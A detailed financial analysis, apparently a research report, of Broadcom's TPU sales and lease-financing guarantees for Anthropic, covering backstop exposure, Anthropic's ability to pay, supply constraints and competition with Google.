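Anthropic's Claude competes with Google's Gemini, and five gigawatts of the 8i could run either at large scale. At Tan's estimate of $30 billion in annual revenue per gigawatt, Anthropic could earn $150 billion a year from the hardware planned for 2027. Tan was defending Broadcom's decision to help finance the laboratories, so his estimate is probably generous. But even a third of that $150 billion would be three times the average of $16.5 billion a year that Google's hosting contract guarantees.

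Google might not have earned that revenue with the same chips, because it would also have needed the buildings, the electricity and enough additional demand for Gemini or its cloud services. Google loses the most if it has empty data-centre space and is waiting for the 8i.

Google also loses some of its role as Anthropic's hosting provider. When Google rents out TPUs, it earns a margin on the whole service and decides when a customer gets more capacity. When the hardware comes from Broadcom, other companies run the machines and Anthropic pays someone other than Google for them. The minimum spending in the hosting contract limits this loss until July 2033, but Anthropic can still place most of its growth elsewhere.

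Refusing to let Broadcom sell TPUs to Anthropic might not have helped Gemini much, because Anthropic has other suppliers. It has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft. It has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, on computing capacity that uses Nvidia chips, though either side can end those agreements after the first months of 2027. Without TPUs, Anthropic would probably have bought more from these companies. Google would then have faced much the same competitor, but one less dependent on Google's technology.

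## How the chips are paid for

Anthropic ordered $21 billion of racks from Broadcom in late 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was about $1.4 billion a quarter. The orders equaled almost four years of sales at that rate. Anthropic's revenue has since grown twelvefold, but its plans have grown too. At Rasgon's price, Broadcom's parts for the five gigawatts planned for 2027 would cost $57.5 billion.

Buyers of AI hardware pay on delivery and earn the money back over several years. Google can afford to wait because its advertising business is so profitable. It also plans to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Google can raise such sums because of its existing profits, and Tan counts it among the four XPU customers that can pay for their own hardware. Anthropic has depended on investors, who put more than $90 billion into the company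 in the early months of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE. That money also has to pay for research, staff and computing power from other suppliers.

### The XPV platform

Broadcom set up the AI XPV platform in June 2026 with Apollo and Blackstone, two large American investment firms. Thuener told analysts that the platform would finance more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028. That is nearly all of the roughly 22 gigawatts that Tan plans to deploy for the two companies.

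A package works like this:

1. Investors led by Apollo and Blackstone lend money to a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own the hardware.
2. The vehicle buys the hardware, and Broadcom receives its money at once.
3. Anthropic leases the hardware from the vehicle for five years.
4. Anthropic's rent pays the investors' interest and repays their loans.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle can lease the hardware to someone else or sell it. Broadcom covers part of any shortfall, up to a limit.

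Broadcom calls its promise in the last step a "residual value guarantee" or a "backstop". Without it, investors would charge more or lend less, because few people know what a used TPU will be worth in 2030.

The first financing package closed in June at $35 billion and pays for the one gigawatt of Ironwood that Broadcom is deploying for Anthropic in 2026. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written shortly before it closed, reported three layers of debt: $6 billion of A1 notes, $25 billion of A2 notes and $4.5 billion of B notes. Holders of the B notes would take the first losses, and Broadcom would support only the senior A1 and A2 notes. The hardware was reportedly going to data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

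The final numbers differ slightly. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, put the vehicle's debt at about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. On the September call, Jack Adair of the research firm Melius asked Thuener whether Broadcom would risk about $29 billion on each later gigawatt. She confirmed the figure for the first package but declined to give a maximum for the whole programme, because Broadcom would judge each deal separately.

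If the programme grew to 20 gigawatts, it would require $700 billion at $35 billion per gigawatt. If the platform paid only for Broadcom's own parts, at Rasgon's figure of $11.5 billion per gigawatt, it would still need $230 billion.

### How much Broadcom could lose

The most Broadcom could lose is $29 billion, and only if Anthropic defaulted when Broadcom's exposure was highest and the hardware turned out to be worthless. Broadcom has no exposure to a rack until the vehicle receives it. Its total exposure grows as the hardware arrives and shrinks with each rent payment.

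Suppose a vehicle leases out hardware for $60 billion, payable at $12 billion a year for five years, and Broadcom backs 72.5% of the outstanding rent. These round numbers are close to those of Broadcom's second backstop.

| Stage | Outstanding rent | Most that Broadcom could owe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing delivered | $0 | $0 |
| Half delivered, no rent paid | $30 billion | $21.8 billion |
| All delivered, no rent paid | $60 billion | $43.5 billion |
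| After two years of rent | $36 billion | $26.1 billion |
| After four years of rent | $12 billion | $8.7 billion |

Anthropic would start paying rent on the first racks before the last ones arrived, so the exposure would peak somewhat below $43.5 billion.

If Anthropic defaulted after two years and another company leased the hardware for half of what Anthropic still owed, the vehicle would be $18 billion short instead of $36 billion. Broadcom would pay about $13 billion if its 72.5% guarantee applied to the remaining shortfall, or about $8 billion if all the new rent went towards the part it guarantees.

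How much the vehicle recovered would depend on why Anthropic failed. If a rival had taken Anthropic's customers, that rival would need more computing power and might want the racks. If demand for AI had fallen generally, hardly anyone would want them. TPUs are also harder to place than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer companies have software that runs well on them. Google is the obvious taker, but it would know that the vehicle had few alternatives. By then the hardware would also be competing with newer chips.

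### The October 2026 backstop

Broadcom reported a second, larger backstop on 27 October. The stock-data site Equibles summarises the filing as a potential liability of about $43 billion once the hardware is deployed, tied to 72.5% of outstanding lease amounts. Neither this summary nor AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026) names the customer, and the AiSeek article treats the filing and the financing plan as separate disclosures.

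The customer is almost certainly Anthropic. The filing concerns an event of 26 October, the same day that Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) described a deal in which a new vehicle buys XPUs and networking parts and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom is providing residual value support for that deal. The amounts are also roughly consistent, since $43 billion is 72.5% of about $59 billion, not far from the $63 billion the vehicle can raise.

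The debt comes in two parts. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the first-lien loans, whose lenders have first claim on the hardware. Blackstone has committed to second-lien loans, which come next in line. Broadcom's support equals the first-lien amount, so the first-lien loans should total about $43 billion, leaving about $20 billion for the second lien.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
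|---|---|---|
| Total financing | $35 billion | $63 billion |
| Hardware | One gigawatt of Ironwood | XPUs and networking, delivered from 2027 |
| Main financiers | Apollo and Blackstone | Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley |
| Broadcom's maximum liability | $29 billion | About $43 billion |
| Debt without Broadcom's support | About $6 billion | About $20 billion |

Broadcom did not describe the October deal as part of the XPV platform, and Apollo is not one of the deal's lead financiers. Thuener said in September that later packages would have their own features, so the deal may be a variation on the same scheme.

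The October deal matters more to the ranking than the June one because it pays for hardware that Broadcom will deliver in 2027. If all $63 billion went on Broadcom's own parts, it would cover all five gigawatts at Rasgon's price. But Equibles refers to racks, and complete systems seem to cost $25 billion to $36 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $63 billion would buy only 1.8 to 2.5 gigawatts, and Anthropic would need another package or its own cash for the rest.

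The deal also makes Broadcom less likely to have to spread its income over a five-year lease, since it will sell the hardware to a separate company.

### The $42 billion of notes

Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic directly by accepting up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent on leased equipment. The agreement took effect on 31 March 2026. Anthropic can't draw cash from it, so it only postpones the rent.

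The notes Anthropic issues to postpone payment carry 9% interest, or 13% if it issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", Rijo reported. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so Anthropic doesn't pay it in cash. After three years, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.31 billion at 9% and $1.47 billion at 13%.

The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, so Broadcom could own part of its largest XPU customer. Broadcom may instead bring in a financing partner to take the notes. In return for the credit, Anthropic put cash in April into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more. Anthropic did not expect to sell any notes before its share listing in November, according to KSL.

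The facility would be least useful in a crisis. The defaults that could make much of Anthropic's rent due at once would also restrict its use of the notes to pay that rent.

The $42 billion and the backstops may overlap, so adding them would not give a reliable total for Broadcom's risk. If the notes and a backstop cover the same lease, each $1 billion of rent that Anthropic pays in notes lowers the October backstop by $725 million but leaves Anthropic owing Broadcom $1 billion. Broadcom's risk would therefore rise by $275 million.

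### Is Broadcom supporting its own sales?

Critics object that Broadcom is helping to create the demand it reports. Its guarantee makes lenders willing to fund the vehicle, which spends the money on Broadcom's chips. Broadcom books the revenue immediately but carries the risk for another five years. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that there was "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies" earning enough to support all the financing. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, said Nvidia was already using its balance sheet this way and Broadcom was "having to follow suit".

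Thuener answered that experienced outside investors "independently underwrite and capitalize the assets", so Broadcom isn't providing the money itself, according to StatementDog's transcript. She described the guarantees as modest and low-risk, saying the AI laboratories were on course for strong profits and the hardware would keep its value. When the banks announced the October deal, Tan said it showed that capital was available to finance the growth in AI computing.

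This is a fair description of where the cash comes from, but it is less convincing about who bears the risk. Broadcom backs up to $72 billion of the $98 billion in the two packages, which is hard to call modest. Lenders with a guarantee from a company as profitable as Broadcom don't need to assess Anthropic very carefully. The independent judgement Thuener refers to applies mostly to the other $26 billion, on which investors could lose money without Broadcom having to compensate them. That is still a large sum, and Blackstone's willingness to provide it is probably the best evidence that someone other than Broadcom thinks Anthropic will pay.

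She also did not mention the $42 billion of notes. Her answer was about the XPV platform, so it did not contradict the note agreement, which was already five months old. But under that agreement, Broadcom itself lends to Anthropic unless it passes the notes to a partner.

Broadcom could probably survive a default. It had $24 billion of cash on 2 August and generated $13.7 billion of free cash flow in the quarter to that date. At that rate, $72 billion is a little over five quarters of free cash flow. It is also less than Broadcom's shareholders' equity, which was $87.7 billion on 3 May. The two backstops shouldn't peak at the same time, because Anthropic will have been paying rent on the 2026 hardware for some time before the last of the 2027 hardware arrives.

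The greater danger is that Broadcom would take several losses at once if Anthropic stopped paying. In the same year, it would have to honour its guarantees and would lose its largest XPU customer. It would also be left with wafers and memory it had ordered for Anthropic's next gigawatts of computing capacity. Tan calls the financing "a great investment" because it allows Anthropic to buy more chips, but linking sales to financing also means that Broadcom would lose more if Anthropic failed.

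Anthropic's prospectus warns of "potential conflicts of interest" in Broadcom's double role, which could affect Anthropic's access to computing power. A customer that owes money to its main hardware supplier is also in a poor position to negotiate prices.

### Can Anthropic pay?

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the third-quarter 2026 figures from Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November in detail. Revenue rose to $16.96 billion from $11.56 billion in the second quarter, but Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

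The operating loss includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes whose value had risen.

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that revenue grew by 47% in the quarter, down from 144% in the previous one. Lower prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. The operating margin, excluding share-based pay and the donation charges, fell from 19% to 15%.

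Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to the donation charges and to $5.0 billion of computing power bought under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than under its multi-year contracts. A good part of that $5.0 billion may have gone to SpaceX, which Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic expects its own leased hardware to replace the short-term capacity at a lower cost. If it does, the Broadcom leases could improve Anthropic's margins while adding to its obligations.

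Those obligations came to about $895.4 billion at the beginning of November, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure and spread over about two decades. That total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The excluded payments probably include those for the TPU capacity that Anthropic expects to buy between 2028 and 2031.

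The $121.3 billion minimum for Google's cloud and the $125.2 billion TPU lease make up more than a quarter of the $895.4 billion. Together they average about $41.5 billion a year, or 61% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. The share would be 72% using the higher figure of $161.2 billion for the Broadcom leases. Anthropic could not comfortably make these payments from its present revenue, because it also has to pay Amazon, Microsoft, its data-centre landlords and its staff. But much of the leased hardware will not arrive until 2027, when revenue should be higher.

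Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit on 30 September. In November it listed on the Nasdaq in the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. The final price was $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Almost all of that should go to Anthropic, since existing shareholders were offering only about 3% of the shares in the November amendment. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, and Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*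 (2026).

The reserves and the proceeds add up to about $228 billion, before subtracting anything Anthropic has spent since September. That would cover the full $125.2 billion lease and leave more than $100 billion, so a default in 2027 is unlikely. Anthropic also no longer strictly needs outside money for next year's chips, as it did when it placed its first orders, and could buy $57.5 billion of Broadcom's parts outright. Leasing lets it keep the cash for its other commitments, which are about four times as large as everything it has in reserve.

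### Tan's $30 billion per gigawatt

Tan defended the financing by citing revenue of $30 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, Anthropic would need about 2.3 gigawatts to generate its $68 billion of annualised revenue. If it was using more than that in the third quarter, it was earning less per gigawatt than Tan estimated.

| Capacity in use | Annual revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| 1.5 gigawatts | $45 billion |
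| 2.3 gigawatts | $30 billion |
| 3 gigawatts | $23 billion |
| 4 gigawatts | $17 billion |

The number of gigawatts Anthropic was using is uncertain. Broadcom was still delivering its one gigawatt for 2026, and Anthropic was also renting computing capacity from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX.

Anthropic's costs offer another way to check Tan's estimate. In the first half of 2026, the company took in $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $8.9 billion on computing power, or about $1.80 of revenue for every dollar of computing. The first XPV package implies rent of about $7 billion a year per gigawatt, before interest. Assuming that interest, electricity and the building bring the full cost to between $10 billion and $12 billion, the same ratio would give $18 billion to $22 billion of revenue per gigawatt. On that assumption, Tan's estimate appears to be about a third to two-thirds too high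 for Anthropic as it operates now. One reason is that most of Anthropic's computing power goes to research and development, which brings in no revenue until later.

Anthropic could fall well short of Tan's $30 billion estimate and still pay its $7 billion rent. Half of that estimate would cover the rent and leave $8 billion for the interest, power, buildings and staff, which would be tight.

The expansion will be harder to pay for. Tan plans to have deployed 16 gigawatts for Anthropic by the end of 2028. At the 2026 price, renting them would cost $112 billion a year, far more than Anthropic's current revenue. To earn $30 billion a year per gigawatt, Anthropic would need annual revenue of $480 billion, seven times what it earns now. Revenue would reach that if it grew by 24% a quarter until the end of 2028, about half the latest rate. If revenue stopped growing, each gigawatt would bring in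 about $4 billion a year but cost $7 billion to rent, and Anthropic could not pay for them.

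## What could delay the chips or send orders elsewhere

Even with the money in place, Broadcom has to find the parts for Anthropic's chips, and Anthropic has to find somewhere to run them. On the September call, Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked Tan whether land, power and buildings were his largest constraint going into fiscal 2027. Tan called them more than a big concern, but said that chips, substrates, memory and buildings could each become the bottleneck at different times.

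### Wafers and substrates

The processor dies need leading-edge wafers, made with TSMC's newest production processes, which fit more circuits into the same area and reduce the power needed per calculation. Very few factories can run these processes, and Broadcom shares TSMC's factories with Nvidia and most other designers of AI chips. A new factory takes years to build and a wafer takes months to process, so Broadcom must reserve capacity long before it knows that a customer's data center will be ready.

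The substrate under each finished package is a small board with many layers. Larger packages need larger substrates with more layers, and one defect can ruin the whole piece. The TPU 8i is a large package, with a processor and eight stacks of memory. Tan said only that substrates had "specific issues", but Broadcom has decided to make some itself.

Broadcom is setting up a substrate plant in Singapore with partners and plans to start using it in fiscal 2027. Tan expects the plant to address "a key part of our supply bottlenecks". Curtis asked whether any XPU customer had decided to use it, and Tan gave the starting date but didn't name a customer. Kawwas said production would begin "shortly". Broadcom expected its capital spending to rise from $532 million in the third quarter to $1.4 billion in the fourth, partly because of this plant.

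New plants usually begin with small volumes and many rejects. If the Singapore plant opened in the summer of 2027, it would contribute little to Anthropic's five gigawatts and more to the ten planned for 2028. Tan also didn't make clear whether the supply he has "secured" for 2027 includes the plant's output. If it does, a late start would threaten the $115 billion forecast; otherwise, the plant could help Broadcom beat it.

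### Memory and optical parts

Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. They stack thin memory chips and connect them vertically, which takes more factory capacity per gigabyte than ordinary memory. If each 8i, with its share of the rack, draws between one and two kilowatts, Anthropic's planned five gigawatts would run 2.5 million to 5 million chips, with 20 million to 40 million stacks. Those stacks would hold four to eight times as many gigabytes as the HBM in the 2026 gigawatt of Ironwood.

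Tan counted HBM, wafers and substrates as part of the supply chain behind his forecasts. But he said Broadcom doesn't necessarily supply server memory, the ordinary memory used by the conventional processor on each board, and that customers have to secure it themselves. A finished TPU can't be used without it. The shortages of HBM and server memory are linked because the same companies make both, and making more of one leaves them less capacity for the other.

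CRN called the memory shortage a crisis that could delay customers' use of Broadcom's products. It also reported that Broadcom does not supply memory, but that probably came from Tan's remark, which was only about server memory. If so, Broadcom could still be buying and reselling HBM, which would be consistent with Thuener's explanation of the falling gross margin.

Optical links between chips are another weak point. Tan said demand for their lasers was fast overtaking the industry's supply. Kawwas said Broadcom is more than tripling the capacity of its laser factories in the United States and Singapore from one year to the next. Harlan Sur of JPMorgan had heard that Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switch was almost sold out, and Kawwas did not dispute it.

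### What Broadcom has ordered

By 3 May 2026, Broadcom had committed to $128 billion of purchases, almost all of them in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and only $4 million in fiscal 2029. This total includes only purchases under enforceable contracts that set quantities, price terms and approximate timing. Broadcom leaves out orders it could cancel without penalty and those with a year or less to run, so its total orders were probably larger.

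These commitments make a general shortage of parts in fiscal 2027 less likely. They don't rule out a shortage of one part, because Broadcom doesn't break the total down into wafers, substrates and memory, and a chip missing any one of these is unusable. Broadcom has also raised its fiscal 2027 forecast since May, so it must have found more supply or become more confident in the supply it had.

### Land, power and buildings

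Tan sounded less certain about buildings than about parts. He told Will Stein of Truist Securities that Broadcom checks how much land, power and building space a customer has before it believes an order will go ahead. A large data centre needs permits, cooling and either a grid connection or its own power plant. Any of these can take longer than making the chips, and Broadcom can't shorten that wait by reserving more wafers.

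Anthropic mostly relies on other companies to build its data centers. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while on 30 June it had $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex*, 2026). The opening dates therefore depend largely on the landlords and their builders.

The best-documented sites are five data centres that Anthropic is getting from Fluidstack. Epoch AI puts their combined critical IT capacity, the power available to the computers excluding cooling, at 1.43 gigawatts. Broadcom's gigawatt of Ironwood chips would take up about 70% of that capacity. Five companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build the sites.

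The table compares this capacity with Broadcom's plan for Anthropic. The last column assumes that further buildings would need loans at the same rate, about $10.6 billion per gigawatt.

| By the end of | Planned TPUs | Fluidstack capacity | Further space needed | Loans for that space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 GW | 1.43 GW | None | None |
| 2027 | 6 GW | 1.43 GW | 4.57 GW | $49 billion |
| 2028 | 16 GW | 1.43 GW | 14.57 GW | $155 billion |

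The five sites average 286 megawatts each, so Anthropic would need about 16 more of that size by the end of 2027. Installing five gigawatts in a year means opening almost 100 megawatts a week.

Anthropic has probably signed for more space than these five sites. Repaying the $15.2 billion of loans over 20 years at 8% interest would take about $31 billion in rent, or $22 billion per gigawatt. Buildings for five gigawatts would then cost Anthropic about $108 billion, before electricity and the landlords' profit. The $321.4 billion of leases could cover that even if $125.2 billion of them were for TPUs. But some of the total may be for other suppliers' computing capacity, and a signed lease does not show when the building will open.

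On this evidence, late buildings are more likely than missing parts to delay Anthropic's 2027 deployment. They would not necessarily delay Broadcom's revenue, because Broadcom usually records a sale when it delivers the hardware. But the investors who buy the hardware depend on Anthropic's rent to repay them. If the rent starts only when the racks are running, they have little reason to pay for racks that will sit in a warehouse for months. Broadcom also has a reason to delay delivery, because its guarantee begins to cover the hardware when the financing company receives it.

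### Anthropic's other suppliers

Anthropic can also buy computing power without Broadcom. It runs Claude on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic spent years developing software that assigns each job to a suitable chip across its cloud providers, according to Forlini's report on the prospectus. Anthropic says this lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier.

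Amazon offers the closest alternative in size. In April 2026, the same month as the 3.5-gigawatt TPU announcement, Anthropic secured up to five gigawatts of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity, according to the finance site inter.capital. Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. Amazon agreed to invest up to another $25 billion in Anthropic, with $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion if Anthropic reaches certain milestones.

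Much of the Nvidia capacity comes from SpaceX. Under the first contract, from May 2026, Anthropic pays up to $45 billion for access to the Colossus and Colossus II clusters until May 2029. The contract has a 90-day exit clause for either side. Further deals through October raised the maximum to $120.5 billion. Citing a draft of the prospectus, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also listed up to $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda, which mainly rent out Nvidia GPUs.

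| Supplier | Hardware | Size | How firmly it binds Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | TPUs and other cloud services | At least $121.3 billion | Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | Trainium | At least $110.0 billion, up to 5 GW | Anthropic owes the minimum even if it doesn't use the capacity |
| Microsoft | Rented cloud capacity | At least $44.9 billion | Anthropic owes the minimum even if it doesn't use the capacity |
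| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Either side can leave |
| Nscale and Lambda | Mainly Nvidia GPUs | Up to $86 billion | The draft gave a maximum |
| Broadcom | TPUs | $125.2 billion lease | Anthropic owes five years of rent |

These contracts affect what Anthropic could cut if its sales disappointed. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its own commitments remain. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined total of at least $276.2 billion, although Sean notes that it pays only as they deliver the capacity. It can get out of the SpaceX contracts more easily, and would have good reason to give up that capacity first, because short-term computing power has cost it much more than its long-term contracts. Broadcom's ten gigawatts for 2028 would be the next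 easiest to reduce, because much of that plan was probably not yet under contract in October.

A delay could send Broadcom's orders elsewhere, depending on the cause. A shortage of wafers or HBM would also affect Amazon and Nvidia, whose AI chips need the same parts. If Anthropic's own data centers were late, it could rent computing capacity from companies whose data centers were already running. If it rented TPUs from Google Cloud, Broadcom would still receive some of that spending, but Google would be the customer. That could reduce Anthropic's lead over Google by lowering Anthropic's purchases from Broadcom and raising Google's.

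Anthropic could also commission a chip of its own. Tan said that Anthropic and OpenAI both want chips optimised for cost and performance, and OpenAI already has one, Jalapeño. He said OpenAI has been working towards its own chip for two or three years. At that pace, a chip that Anthropic began now would arrive in late 2028 at the earliest, too late to replace the 8i in 2027. Broadcom might be hired to develop it, and Google would then lose more than Broadcom would.

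### Who chooses the chip

Vivek Arya questioned whether Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own chips. A company that provides a site or the money may have its own view about which chips to use. Arya said that such companies were sometimes "NVIDIA-related entities", and asked why Tan was certain that Broadcom would get the business in 2027 and 2028.

"Short term, you're right," Tan said, but he expected both companies to run their own data centres in the long term, and said this was already happening.

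The opening of Anthropic's first dedicated site supports Tan's view, and the prospectus says Anthropic Direct will take a growing share of Anthropic's computing investment. But Arya asked about the next two years, which "long term" does not cover. Anthropic Direct also leaves the property and power to contractors, so Anthropic is still some way from running data centres as Google does.

The contracts for 2026 and 2027 are better evidence than Tan's answer. The October financing pays for XPUs and networking parts, so Anthropic can't spend that money on Nvidia GPUs. Google has promised conditional support to the companies building the five Fluidstack sites if Fluidstack stops paying. Google designed the TPU and presumably prefers to support buildings that use it. In both cases, the companies providing money or guarantees have good reason to favour Broadcom's chips.

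Arya's objection is stronger for 2028, when Anthropic would need about ten gigawatts of additional data-center space. If Amazon or Microsoft supplied that space, either could ask Anthropic to use the chips already there. Anthropic could resist more easily now that it has raised $81.3 billion, but it might still have to accept those chips if it were short of space.

Anthropic also has to choose chips again during the life of a site. Some of its power agreements last 20 years, while its chip leases last five, according to Global Data Center Hub. A building that opens with TPUs in 2027 could change chips three times before its power contract ends. Broadcom would have to compete for each replacement, though the existing cooling and wiring might make it easier to keep using TPUs.

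### A delayed or cancelled order

A delay would cost Broadcom much less than a cancellation. At Rasgon's price, each gigawatt that slipped from fiscal 2027 into fiscal 2028 would move $11.5 billion of revenue with it, or 10% of the AI forecast for fiscal 2027. If Broadcom had already bought the parts, it would hold roughly $4 billion of them in inventory until the building was ready. That could nearly double its inventory, which was worth $4.5 billion on 2 August.

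If Anthropic cancelled half of its five gigawatts and Broadcom found no other buyer, Broadcom would lose about $29 billion of revenue and, at its semiconductor business's 67% gross margin, about $19 billion of gross profit. Cutting operating expenses would not save much, because they are only 6% of that business's revenue. Broadcom might also be left with almost $10 billion of unsold parts. XPUs probably earn a lower margin than the semiconductor business's average, which would make the lost profit smaller and the cost of the unsold parts higher.

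Broadcom's purchase commitments increase this risk. On 3 May it had committed to buy $128 billion of goods and services and had $164.6 billion of firm customer orders. Even if all those orders had been for chips, the parts would have cost about $55 billion at the same margin, or $82 billion if XPUs cost half their selling price to make. At least $46 billion of the purchases therefore had no firm customer order behind them. Broadcom has probably signed more orders since, and customers rarely use their rights to cancel, but in May it was carrying a good part of the risk itself.

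The lease gives Broadcom some protection because Anthropic cannot simply return the hardware when it no longer needs it. Advance payments offer less protection. As of 3 May, Broadcom had billed customers $14.2 billion for goods and services it had not yet delivered, but customers could end the contracts behind about 64% of that amount at will. The total covers software as well as chips, so only some of it could offset a cancelled TPU order.

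Broadcom's best protection against Anthropic cutting its orders may be that Anthropic is buying Google's chip. Google already runs its own models on the 8i, so Broadcom could offer it the chips Anthropic gave up. Tan says demand for 2027 exceeds his forecast, and Google says it is short of supply. If only Anthropic ran into trouble, Google could probably take many of the chips, provided it had room for them. But Google might be cutting its own orders too if demand for AI fell generally.

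Such a transfer would protect Broadcom's revenue but could quickly make Google the larger customer again. Each gigawatt moved from Anthropic to Google would narrow the gap by two gigawatts. If Anthropic's order were five gigawatts and Google's 2.7, moving 1.2 gigawatts would put Google ahead.
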